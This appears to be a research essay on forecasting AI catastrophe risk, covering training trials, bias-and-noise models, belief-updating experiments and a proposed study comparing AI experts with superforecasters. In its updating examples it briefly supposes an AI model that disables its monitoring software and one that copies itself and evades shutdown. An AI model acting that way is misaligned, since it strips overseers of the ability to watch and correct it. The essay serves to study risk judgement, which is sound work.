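Each kind of forecaster would have a different pattern of scores only if change were fast on some questions and slow on others. If it were fast on every question, someone who always expects fast change would score as well as someone who forecasts well on every subject, and the same problem would arise if change were always slow. Nobody can know in advance which changes will be fast, so the organisers would have to choose questions from many fields and expect a mix. Questions about AI could cover benchmark scores, how many companies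 use AI and how it affects employment. The other questions could cover vaccines, batteries, malaria deaths and the number of nuclear warheads.

The organisers should also match the questions for base rate and difficulty. For each quantity, they could use its history to choose a threshold that similar quantities have passed in, say, one period out of five. They could then select questions on which a simple trend forecast would have made errors of similar size in the past. Otherwise, a group might look skilled on AI only because the AI questions were easier.

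Every participant should answer every question. At five minutes each, 100 questions about AI and 100 about other subjects would take about 17 hours. That is a lot to ask of an expert, but Clancy says XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Besides AI experts and superforecasters, the test should include experts on subjects that have little to do with danger, such as materials science. Their answers would help to show whether high estimates of risk come from expertise in general or from the kind of person who studies catastrophes.

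The same people would also forecast long-run risks, with questions that separate the explanations for Clancy's correlation. They would estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact, and then the chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity, to separate fear of the event from a belief that society is fragile. They would also forecast a few rare events whose frequency is known from long records, such as deaths from lightning, to show how each person uses small numbers. Finally, they would forecast pandemics and nuclear war on the assumption that AI gets no better than it is today, to remove AI as a cause.

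If AI experts still gave higher risk forecasts than superforecasters for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war after these adjustments, general pessimism would be a good explanation for at least part of the AI gap. If the gap remained only on AI, the explanation would have to be specific to AI, such as knowledge, training or an earlier belief that led people into the field. Accuracy on the 200 short-run questions would then help show whether the experts' beliefs about AI come with better AI forecasts, but not how well anyone can forecast as far ahead as the end of the century.

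## What experiments on training and updating show

Forecasting training is the easiest of the five candidate causes to test by experiment, because researchers can assign it at random. The Good Judgment Project did this and found that a course of about 45 minutes made people better forecasters for months. But the course mainly made their forecasts less erratic, not lower, so it probably doesn't explain why superforecasters think an AI catastrophe is so unlikely. Experiments that gave people arguments about AI risk have been much less precise, and it is hard to tell from them who changed their mind and who just gave a different answer the second time.

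### Forty-five minutes of training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the training trial. In the first year, the project randomly assigned participants to probability training, scenario training or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams.

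Probability training taught people to look for reference classes (groups of similar past cases), to average estimates from models, polls and experts, and to extend past trends. It also taught them to guard against overconfidence and neglecting base rates. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better) at different times while a question was open. All rows except the last are for people who worked alone.

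| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, probability training improved scores by 10% in the first year and 8% in the second. The second figure may be too low because that year's untrained group included people who had taken scenario training the year before. Participants took the course at the start of a season of eight to eleven months, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end. The project repeated the trial for two more years and found improvements of 6% and 7%.

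People could become superforecasters without training. The first 60 were the top five from each of the twelve combinations of training and teamwork, so 20 of them had received no training when they earned the title. In the middle weeks of the second year, the superforecasters' scores (lower is better) were about half those of untrained people, a far bigger difference than training made. Some of that difference came from working in elite teams, so it doesn't measure aptitude alone. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants from the same two years, reports that political knowledge, open-mindedness, cognitive ability, training and teamwork all predicted accuracy.

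### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, worked out which kinds of error the training had reduced. They illustrate the three parts of their model with a game in which forecasters estimate the chance that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times, which is 25%.

Suppose forecasters must predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary because she has real information. A forecaster who sees nothing and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36%. His error is bias, since it always goes in the same direction. A third forecaster sees the toss of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss. He also says 50% or 0%, but the variation in his forecasts is noise because it is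 unrelated to the outcome.

For real events, the model imagines a hidden number that sums up everything relevant, and the event happens if this number is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading of that number, which may be wrong. Then:

bias = average reading − average hidden number

information = covariance of the reading and the hidden number

noise = variance of the reading − information

forecast = Φ(reading / √(1 − information))

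Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1.88) is 3%. It takes forecasts on many questions to tell how much of an error is bias and how much is noise, because only the noise averages out.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to Good Judgment Project questions that were open for at most 180 days, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The table shows how much each kind of improvement reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the first group's score.

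| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people translate hunches into numbers more consistently. Someone who has learned that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, is less likely to switch between them for no reason. The noise estimate could also include systematic errors that the model doesn't account for, though the model's estimates were fairly accurate on simulated data.

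The XPT gap on AI risk is a difference between medians. In the model, independent noise pushes as many readings up as down, so reducing it does not move the median of a large group. The published estimates imply that the median untrained individual gave a 30% chance of change on these questions, and the median trained individual gave 29%. To lower the AI experts' median for extinction from 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, a course would have to reduce bias by about 0.64 on the model's scale, assuming that information stays at the level of trained individuals. The actual course reduced bias by about 0.01, and the upper end of the 95% range was 0.04.

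Training could still lower a group's mean by reducing the scatter in its forecasts. Suppose the forecasts have a median of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 on the model's scale. Their mean is about 9.2%, because the high forecasts raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. If training halved the standard deviation, the mean would fall to 4.6% and the median would stay at 3%. Surveys that report a mean may therefore make a group look more worried than its typical member is.

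Superforecasters give lower probabilities of change than untrained people, as well as less noisy forecasts. The estimates imply a median forecast of change of 28% for untrained individuals and 7% for superforecasters, a roughly fivefold difference in odds. Change happened on about a fifth of the questions. The superforecasters' low forecasts were mostly justified, since they had more information and their scores were much better. But a difference of this size on ordinary political questions makes it less surprising that superforecasters also give lower probabilities for AI risk. The untrained volunteers were not experts on the questions, so the comparison doesn't show that superforecasters and AI experts differ in the same way.

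One sign that superforecasters' estimates were too low is that they became more biased than ordinary trained teams in about the last ten days before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues think some of them were trying to come first. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% worsens their expected Brier score only from 0.095 to 0.099, and scores slightly better than an honest forecaster 19 times out of 20. Their explanation is a guess, but if tournaments do encourage forecasters to understate small chances, superforecasters might do the same on questions about extinction.

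### From elections to extinction

The Good Judgment Project did not test whether training changed people's beliefs about AI, and its results may not apply to them. Its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and leaderboards showed forecasters how well they were doing. People forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100 will get no such feedback. IARPA, the agency that ran the tournament, also chose varied questions so that specialised knowledge would matter as little as possible, but such knowledge may be part of what separates AI experts from superforecasters.

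The advice to use reference classes is also harder to follow for AI. In the project's fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on reference classes were more accurate. Two people forecasting a change of government will usually count similar cases, but they may disagree about what to compare AI with, so training could even widen their disagreement.

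However, training might affect AI forecasts more than the model suggests. The bias estimate is an average over many questions, and a course could lower forecasts of unprecedented events while raising others. To find out, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of AI experts and ask all of them for AI forecasts afterwards.

### Giving people the arguments

If the gap exists because superforecasters haven't absorbed the case for AI risk, hearing the case should raise people's estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments and common questions to him for 35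 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The table groups people by how much they said they already knew about the arguments, and leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

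| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to the newcomers and the experts had already taken them into account. But then the experts should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's answers before the event. Perhaps the experts also knew more counterarguments, or only newcomers who were already worried chose to attend a talk with that title. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so the fall in the experts' estimates could easily be chance.

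The event had no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Social pressure could explain why 29 people moved up and only six moved down, since they had just spent an hour with a speaker who argued for a high number. Random changes can't easily explain it, because they would go up about as often as down. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just been surprised by an argument may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. If Kestin and Soares had given a random half of the audience the second survey just before the talk, they could have measured how much answers change without the talk.

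Even so, the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. At that rate, it would take about eight such evenings to close the eightfold gap in odds between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

An AI Impacts poll shows how much answers can change for other reasons. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of power, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated the chance again. One argument, listed in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, was that people will build highly competent systems with their own goals and fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Another was a decoy stating only that AI might contribute a lot to music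 production.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments for the main round, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, with 20% of people raising their estimates and 15% lowering them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large between the two groups would occur about one time in fifteen. Comparing the rounds also gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people within one round would, because different people took part each time.

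Readers found the decoy the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was also the third worst at raising estimates. With only about 45 people per argument, these rankings depend a lot on luck, but the result suggests that readers will call an argument compelling even when it gives them no reason to worry. Finding an argument compelling is therefore poor evidence that a reader updated on it.

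An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates, but the participants' response may have been reasonable. A commenter pointed out that the argument mentions experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. The median participant started at 11%, so this gave many of them a reason to lower their estimates. The same information could reasonably raise the estimate of a superforecaster who started below 5%.

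The answer format also affected people's estimates and how often they changed them. AI Impacts had some people type a number, others move a slider and others press a button for a range. Those with sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy and did not check it carefully for errors. Even so, any study that compares experts with superforecasters should give both groups the same answer format.

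Larger studies of messages about AI have addressed different questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment on AI's economic effects with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least, and those about jobs and children most. This doesn't show what people believe about the risk, since someone can think extinction is fairly likely and still be more willing to campaign about their job.

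### Controlled updating, step by step

The Harvard and AI Impacts surveys show whether people's answers changed, but not whether they changed by the right amount. Controlled updating experiments can show both, because the researcher also finds out in advance what each person thinks the evidence would mean. Participants in these experiments actually respond to evidence, whereas those in the collaboration on AI risk predicted how they would respond to future events.

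Suppose a laboratory has tested whether a new AI model will disable the software that monitors it, but has not yet published the result. An expert and a superforecaster go through the following steps. All the numbers are invented.

1. The researcher asks for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The expert says 12% and the superforecaster says 2%.
2. The researcher asks how probable it is that the model disabled the software, first if AI will cause a catastrophe and then if it won't. The expert says 60% and 30%, a likelihood ratio of 2. The superforecaster says 50% and 40%, a ratio of 1.25.
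3. Both read the same report, which says that the model did disable the software.
4. The researcher asks for the probability of catastrophe again. The expert says 30% and the superforecaster says 2.1%.
5. The researcher compares these answers with what Bayes' rule gives.

| | Expert | Superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the report | 0.136 | 0.0204 |
| Likelihood ratio they stated | 2 | 1.25 |
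| Probability by Bayes' rule | 21.4% | 2.5% |
| Probability they gave | 30% | 2.1% |
| Factor by which their odds actually rose | 3.14 | 1.05 |

Given how each said they read the evidence, the expert updated more than Bayes' rule implies and the superforecaster updated less. The expert's final odds are 20 times the superforecaster's. This gap is the product of three factors that we could not have separated using the forecasts alone: 6.7 from their starting odds, 1.6 from their stated readings of the evidence, and 1.9 from their departures from Bayes' rule.

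The second step has to come before the third, because people who know a result tend to think they expected it all along. But participants who have just stated two likelihoods may use them to calculate an answer they would not otherwise have given. Asking only a random half of the participants for likelihoods would show how much this changes their answers.

Small changes in small probabilities are also hard to measure. The superforecaster should have gone from 2% to 2.5%, but someone who rounds to whole numbers can't report that. With AI Impacts' buttons, both answers would fall in the 1–5% range, so the researcher would see no update. Asking for odds would help, as would using evidence strong enough to produce a visible change.

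The procedure suits test results better than arguments. To give a likelihood ratio for an argument, a person has to judge how likely it is that such a good argument would exist if AI were safe, which is hard because clever people can argue well for false conclusions. Judging several arguments together is harder still. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* objected to assigning each argument its own likelihood ratio, because the arguments are not independent. Someone who has already accepted that AI will have harmful goals should update less on a second argument that relies on the same claim.

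A person can also follow Bayes' rule and still be wrong. An answer of 2.5% would have been consistent with the superforecaster's stated likelihoods of 50% and 40%, but those likelihoods could be badly wrong. Nobody knows the correct likelihoods for this evidence.

### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid that problem by assigning the prior and the likelihoods themselves. For example, a computer chooses urn A with a 5% chance and urn B otherwise. In urn A, 80% of the balls are red, and in urn B, 20% are. The computer draws a red ball, and participants estimate the chance that it came from urn A. The prior odds are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the correct odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 17.4%.

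A wrong answer can come from giving the prior or the evidence the wrong weight. We can write this as:

log of final odds = a × log of prior odds + b × log of likelihood ratio

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. If they give the prior half its weight (a = 0.5), they will say 48% instead of 17.4%. If they give the evidence half its weight (b = 0.5), they will say 9.5%. To measure the two weights separately, researchers can first make both urns equally likely. The log of the prior odds is then zero, so any error comes from b. A second task with unequal chances then lets them estimate a.

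Underweighting the prior is known as base-rate neglect. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that it can make someone less confident in a belief after seeing evidence for it. If a person at 90% sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, their odds should go from 9 to 18. But if they give their prior a weight of a = 0.5, their odds first shrink to 3, the square root of 9, and then double to 6, which is a probability of 86%. The mistake is in how they updated, and they may have had excellent reasons for their prior of 90%.

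If AI experts and superforecasters did equally well on such tasks, a general inability to handle probabilities would be a poor explanation of their disagreement. If the experts consistently gave base rates too little weight, that might help explain their higher estimates. But people who reason well about urns may not reason as well about a subject that people have argued about for years. The tasks should also include weak evidence, since people in experiments tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

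### How far beliefs should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that doesn't require anyone to know what the evidence means. It needs only a record of a person's probabilities over time. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct prior:

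expected movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p)

In the coin game, a person starts with a 25% probability that both tosses will be heads. If the first toss is tails, they drop to zero, which gives a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, they rise to 50%, then go to 100% or 0% after the second toss, which gives a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the expected movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

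The rule holds because, when a probability changes from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A Bayesian with a correct prior expects p′ to equal p on average, so this expression averages zero. Too much movement may come from neglecting base rates or overreacting to news, and too little may come from underreacting or looking for confirmation.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 Good Judgment Project forecasters on nearly 300 events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. Random errors in writing down a probability also create extra movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce a 20% excess. Random fluctuations in people's actual beliefs would be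 a failure to update properly, and would fit with the noise that Satopää and colleagues found in the same tournament.

The test needs an impractical amount of data for questions about extinction. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement is at least 3. A forecaster who starts at 3% should expect a total movement of only 0.029 before the question resolves, so researchers would need about 100 independent questions like it. At 0.38%, they would need nearly 800. A dozen questions that start at 50% would be enough, so the test is much better suited to short-run questions about AI.

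People can also pass the test by ignoring the evidence. Someone who never changes their forecast passes because their movement and reduction in uncertainty are both zero. The test therefore can't show whether the many XPT participants who hardly changed their forecasts had already considered the arguments or had stopped paying attention to them.

A person who updates correctly may still fail this test because their prior is wrong. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to each of many events that happen half the time, then learns the outcomes and correctly moves to 100% or 0%. Their average movement is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, while their uncertainty falls by only 0.16, so they appear to move about twice as much as they should. If the events happened only 5% of the time, the average movement would be 0.07, and the same person would appear to move too little.

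This test could easily mislead someone comparing superforecasters with experts. On the four AI results that surprised both groups in the XPT, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. If both had moved straight to 100% when they learned the results, the superforecasters would have moved about nine times as much as the test allows, and the experts about three times. Neither group would have updated wrongly, but the superforecasters would look worse, only because they started further from the outcomes and all four questions turned out the same way.

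## A study that could separate the causes

A single study could test most of the possible causes if it separated knowledge of AI from forecasting skill and randomly assigned everything researchers can assign. Nobody has run such a study. The design below combines parts of existing tournaments and experiments, and all its results are invented.

### Four groups of people

The XPT compared people who knew a lot about AI with people who had proven forecasting skill, so it couldn't separate the effects of the two. The new study would have four groups: AI experts who forecast well, AI experts who don't, non-experts who forecast well, and non-experts who don't. If forecasting aptitude explains the superforecasters' lower estimates, the AI experts who forecast well should give similarly low estimates. If the gap comes from knowledge of AI, or from whatever leads people to acquire it, their estimates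 should be closer to those of the other AI experts.

Non-experts would be easy to find. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 832 members of its public sample had already answered up to 24 short-run questions in an earlier project. It compared the more accurate half with the rest on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups did not differ significantly on half of the forecasts, while the more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. So the better forecasters among these non-experts didn't have a consistently different view of AI. But the forecasts were about progress rather than catastrophe, and 24 questions measure skill only roughly.

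Few AI experts have entered forecasting tournaments, but researchers could test them in an hour. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint from a Forecasting Research Institute team led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a test that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. Test scores explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a cut-off there would put a third of them in the wrong group. Researchers should also analyse the full scores, since people just above and just below a cut-off hardly differ.

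### Three lotteries

The first lottery would give half of each group a short course in forecasting, like the one in the Good Judgment Project. The other half would take an unrelated course of the same length, so that both halves expect to learn something. Everyone would take the proficiency test before the courses begin, because it measures Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates, which a forecasting course may improve.

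The second lottery would assign a course on AI, covering how companies build and test AI systems, why some researchers fear them, and why others don't. People concerned about AI risk and sceptics should write the course together, or the study may only show that one side can persuade people. AI experts should enter this lottery too. Most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, so the course would probably teach many of them something.

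The third lottery would determine which evidence each participant sees. Researchers could collect a dozen unpublished reports about AI systems, some alarming and some reassuring, and give each participant four of them in random order. Participants would follow the controlled-updating procedure for each report, stating a probability and two likelihoods before reading it and a new probability afterwards. They would also read a report on an unrelated subject, so that researchers could measure how much answers change without relevant evidence.

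Everyone would then answer the same short-run questions about AI and other subjects, matched for difficulty, as in a cross-domain test. Writing and resolving hundreds of questions used to take a lot of work, but Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 varied questions and resolved them several months later. People would still have to select the questions and check the answers. As on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, participants should work alone and receive rewards for accuracy. Working alone would prevent team discussion from blurring the differences between groups.

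### Starting point, sensitivity and noise

A simple model describes each answer:

log of final odds = starting point + sensitivity × strength of evidence + noise

The starting point is the log of the person's odds before reading a report, and the strength of the evidence is the log of its likelihood ratio. Nobody knows the correct ratio for a real report about AI, so a separate panel, half concerned and half sceptical, would estimate it. A person with a sensitivity of 1 responds as strongly as the panel thinks they should, and a person with a sensitivity of 0.5 responds half as strongly on the log scale. Noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of a slip, a change of mood or different rounding.

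If the panel gives a report a likelihood ratio of 4, the report should double a person's odds twice. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 32 and has a sensitivity of 1 moves to 1 to 8. With a sensitivity of 0.5, their odds double only once, to 1 to 16.

The stated likelihoods show why a person's sensitivity is low. Suppose someone's odds of an AI catastrophe only double after this report. If they had said beforehand that the result was twice as probable in a world where AI causes a catastrophe as in one where it doesn't, they updated correctly on their own reading of the evidence. If they had said four times, they agreed with the panel about what the evidence meant but updated too little.

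The table shows what we would expect to find if each cause were the main reason for the gap.

| Cause | Starting point | Sensitivity | Noise | Accuracy | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude | Lower among good forecasters, whether or not they know AI | Closer to the correct value on tasks with a known answer | Lower among good forecasters | Higher among good forecasters | Similar differences on every subject |
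| Priors | Higher among AI experts, however well they forecast | No difference | No difference | No difference, unless the questions test the belief in dispute | A gap only where that belief matters |
| Professional training | Higher among AI experts, and rises during their training | Higher among AI experts for the kinds of evidence their field trusts | Lower among AI experts on AI questions | Higher among AI experts on AI questions, if the training is sound | Other experts differ from outsiders in their own fields |
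| Forecasting training | Lower in the half who took the course | Closer to the correct value after the course | Lower after the course | Higher after the course | Similar effects on every subject |
| Selection | Already higher among people about to enter the field | No difference | No difference | No difference | Higher on every subject if the field attracts pessimists, or only on AI if it attracts people worried about AI |

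More than one row could fit the results, since training or selection may be the source of a person's prior.

### Eight invented forecasters

Suppose two experts and two superforecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. All four read an alarming report with a likelihood ratio of 4, then a reassuring one with a ratio of 1/4. Someone who responds consistently should return to their original estimate.

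| Person | AI expert | Forecasts well | Odds at the start | After the alarming report | After the reassuring report | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 to 64 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 16 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1 to 16 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 64 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 to 128 | 1 to 32 | 1 to 128 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 1 to 32 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 32 | 1 |
| 5 | No | No | 1 to 32 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | 0.5 |
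| 6 | No | No | 1 to 512 | 1 to 512 | 1 to 2,048 | 0.5 |
| 7 | No | Yes | 1 to 512 | 1 to 256 | 1 to 512 | 0.5 |
| 8 | No | Yes | 1 to 128 | 1 to 64 | 1 to 128 | 0.5 |

The first person's odds double three times after the alarming report and halve once after the reassuring one. The panel expected two doublings and two halvings. Both total four moves, so the person's sensitivity is 1, but their final odds are four times their starting odds. In the model this counts as noise, though with only two reports we can't rule out that the person responds more strongly to bad news than to good.

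We can average the starting odds in each group with the geometric mean. AI experts who forecast badly start at 1 to 32, and non-experts who forecast well start at 1 to 256, an eightfold gap like the one in the XPT. AI experts who forecast well start at 1 to 64, and non-experts who forecast badly start at 1 to 128. So AI experts start with four times the odds of non-experts who forecast equally well, and among both experts and non-experts, good forecasters start with half the odds of bad ones. Multiplied together, these two differences account for the eightfold gap.

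We could learn more about the causes from the lotteries. Suppose that non-experts who took the AI course had an average sensitivity of 0.9 instead of 0.5, but the same starting odds as those who didn't. Missing knowledge would then explain most of the difference in sensitivity, but none of the fourfold difference in starting odds. Suppose also that the forecasting course reduced noise and left starting odds unchanged. The good forecasters' lower starting odds would then have to come from something that a short course doesn't teach, such as aptitude.

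The fourfold difference could still come from evidence that people saw before the study. If everyone started with the same odds and then saw two alarming findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, AI experts with a sensitivity of 1 would multiply their odds by 16, and superforecasters with a sensitivity of 0.5 would multiply theirs by 4. The AI experts would then enter the study with odds four times as high.

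### How many people it would take

Eight people are far too few for a real study. To compare two groups of equal size, researchers need roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If people's sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group and we want to detect a difference of 0.2 between groups, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 6.25 = 98 people per group.

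A difference of 0.2 makes the groups' odds differ by a factor of 1.32 after one report with a likelihood ratio of 4. The gap would compound with each independent report, reaching eightfold after seven or eight of that strength.

| People per group | Smallest difference detectable if the standard deviation is 0.5 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 98 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
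| 392 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A study the size of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, which had 11 people on each side, could detect only a difference of about 0.6 or more. That would require the AI experts to respond at full strength while the superforecasters responded at less than half strength.

The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption, but we can check it roughly against forecasts from the collaboration, which Rosenberg and colleagues report. A finding that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.10 for Blake, 1.48 for Yael, 1.18 for Flint and 1.26 for Riley. If we take the logs of these multipliers and scale them to average 1, their standard deviation is about 0.57, which would raise the requirement to roughly 130 people per group.

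The true spread is probably larger, because the median sceptic's odds would rise about tenfold, while Zoe, a concerned participant, said the finding would make her a bit less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* replication package includes every participant's conditional forecasts, so researchers could use them to estimate the spread before choosing a sample size. They could also reduce the spread by using reports that are less open to different interpretations.

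The reports also need to be strong, because noise in the measured change makes each person's sensitivity harder to measure. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, so that it typically multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.65. Researchers would then need about 149 people per group with one report that has a likelihood ratio of 4, 111 with four such reports, and more than 2,000 with a single report that has a ratio of 1.25.

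Starting points vary even more than sensitivities, including among people who know AI well. Field contrasts two AI researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who gives an AI catastrophe a 99% chance, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. If the standard deviation of starting log odds is 2.5, about two thirds of a group are within a factor of 12 of its average. With 98 people in each group, the study could then detect a 2.7-fold difference in odds between two groups. If it compared all 196 good forecasters with the other 196 people, it could detect a twofold difference.

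The same combined comparison would apply to the courses. If half of the 392 participants were assigned to each course, the study could detect an average effect on sensitivity as small as about 0.14. It could detect a difference between a course's effects on experts and non-experts only if that difference were at least about 0.28.

Studies of belief updating can be much larger when they recruit from the public. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans that tested whether political ideology is related to how well people update on evidence. AI experts are much harder to recruit. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* identified 4,013 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey. If a fifth of AI experts forecast as well as superforecasters, finding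 98 who do would require testing 490 and probably inviting about 7,000. If half dropped out before the end, as the XPT's experts reportedly did, both numbers would double.

### Careers can't be assigned by lottery

Researchers can randomly assign a 45-minute course, but not a ten-year career or a belief that someone has held since they were a student. Even a large effect from the AI course wouldn't show how years of research affect a person's judgment. The best substitute is to survey students before they choose a field and every year afterward. If those who later enter AI safety are already more worried than their classmates, selection explains at least part of the gap. If they become more worried only after they start, training or new colleagues are more likely explanations, though a student may also choose a field because they have started to worry.

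AI experts who forecast well may be unusual in other ways. Someone who works on machine learning and also enters forecasting tournaments may have taken up forecasting because they worry about AI. The proficiency test can reduce this problem by identifying skilled forecasters among experts who have never entered a tournament. Researchers can also weight the answers so that participants match the wider field in age, citations and similar traits. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its panel and found that the median effect on its forecasts was zero. But if worried experts are more likely to take part, weighting can't correct for that, since nobody knows how worried those who don't take part are.

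### Old news and unreliable likelihoods

People who follow AI will already know much of the published evidence. An expert who heard about a test result last year has already included it in their initial forecast, so they will barely change that forecast when shown the result and will seem insensitive to evidence. Using unpublished results would solve most of this problem, if companies and evaluators are willing to share them. Participants should still say whether they had heard of each result or guessed it from rumours. Researchers could invent results instead, but people may respond differently to a finding they know is fictional.

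Stated likelihoods may be rationalisations. Someone who is sure that AI is safe may call every result equally probable in a safe and a dangerous world to keep their forecast unchanged. People can also be inconsistent without any such motive. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 conditional forecasts (2%) because they were logically incoherent. The researchers also asked participants twice about a series of increasingly deadly disasters caused by AI. When the concerned group had ten minutes, this was one of the events that would worry them most. When they had an hour, the median participant said it would lower their forecast of existential catastrophe to 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%.

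Some of this confusion comes from the question itself. A forecaster who associates new regulation with a higher risk of catastrophe might think the regulation is harmful, or that governments would pass it only if AI had become frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants meant the second. Researchers can make this clearer by asking how probable the event would be in a safe world and in a dangerous one. They could also repeat some likelihood questions a month later and give less weight to people whose answers change a lot.

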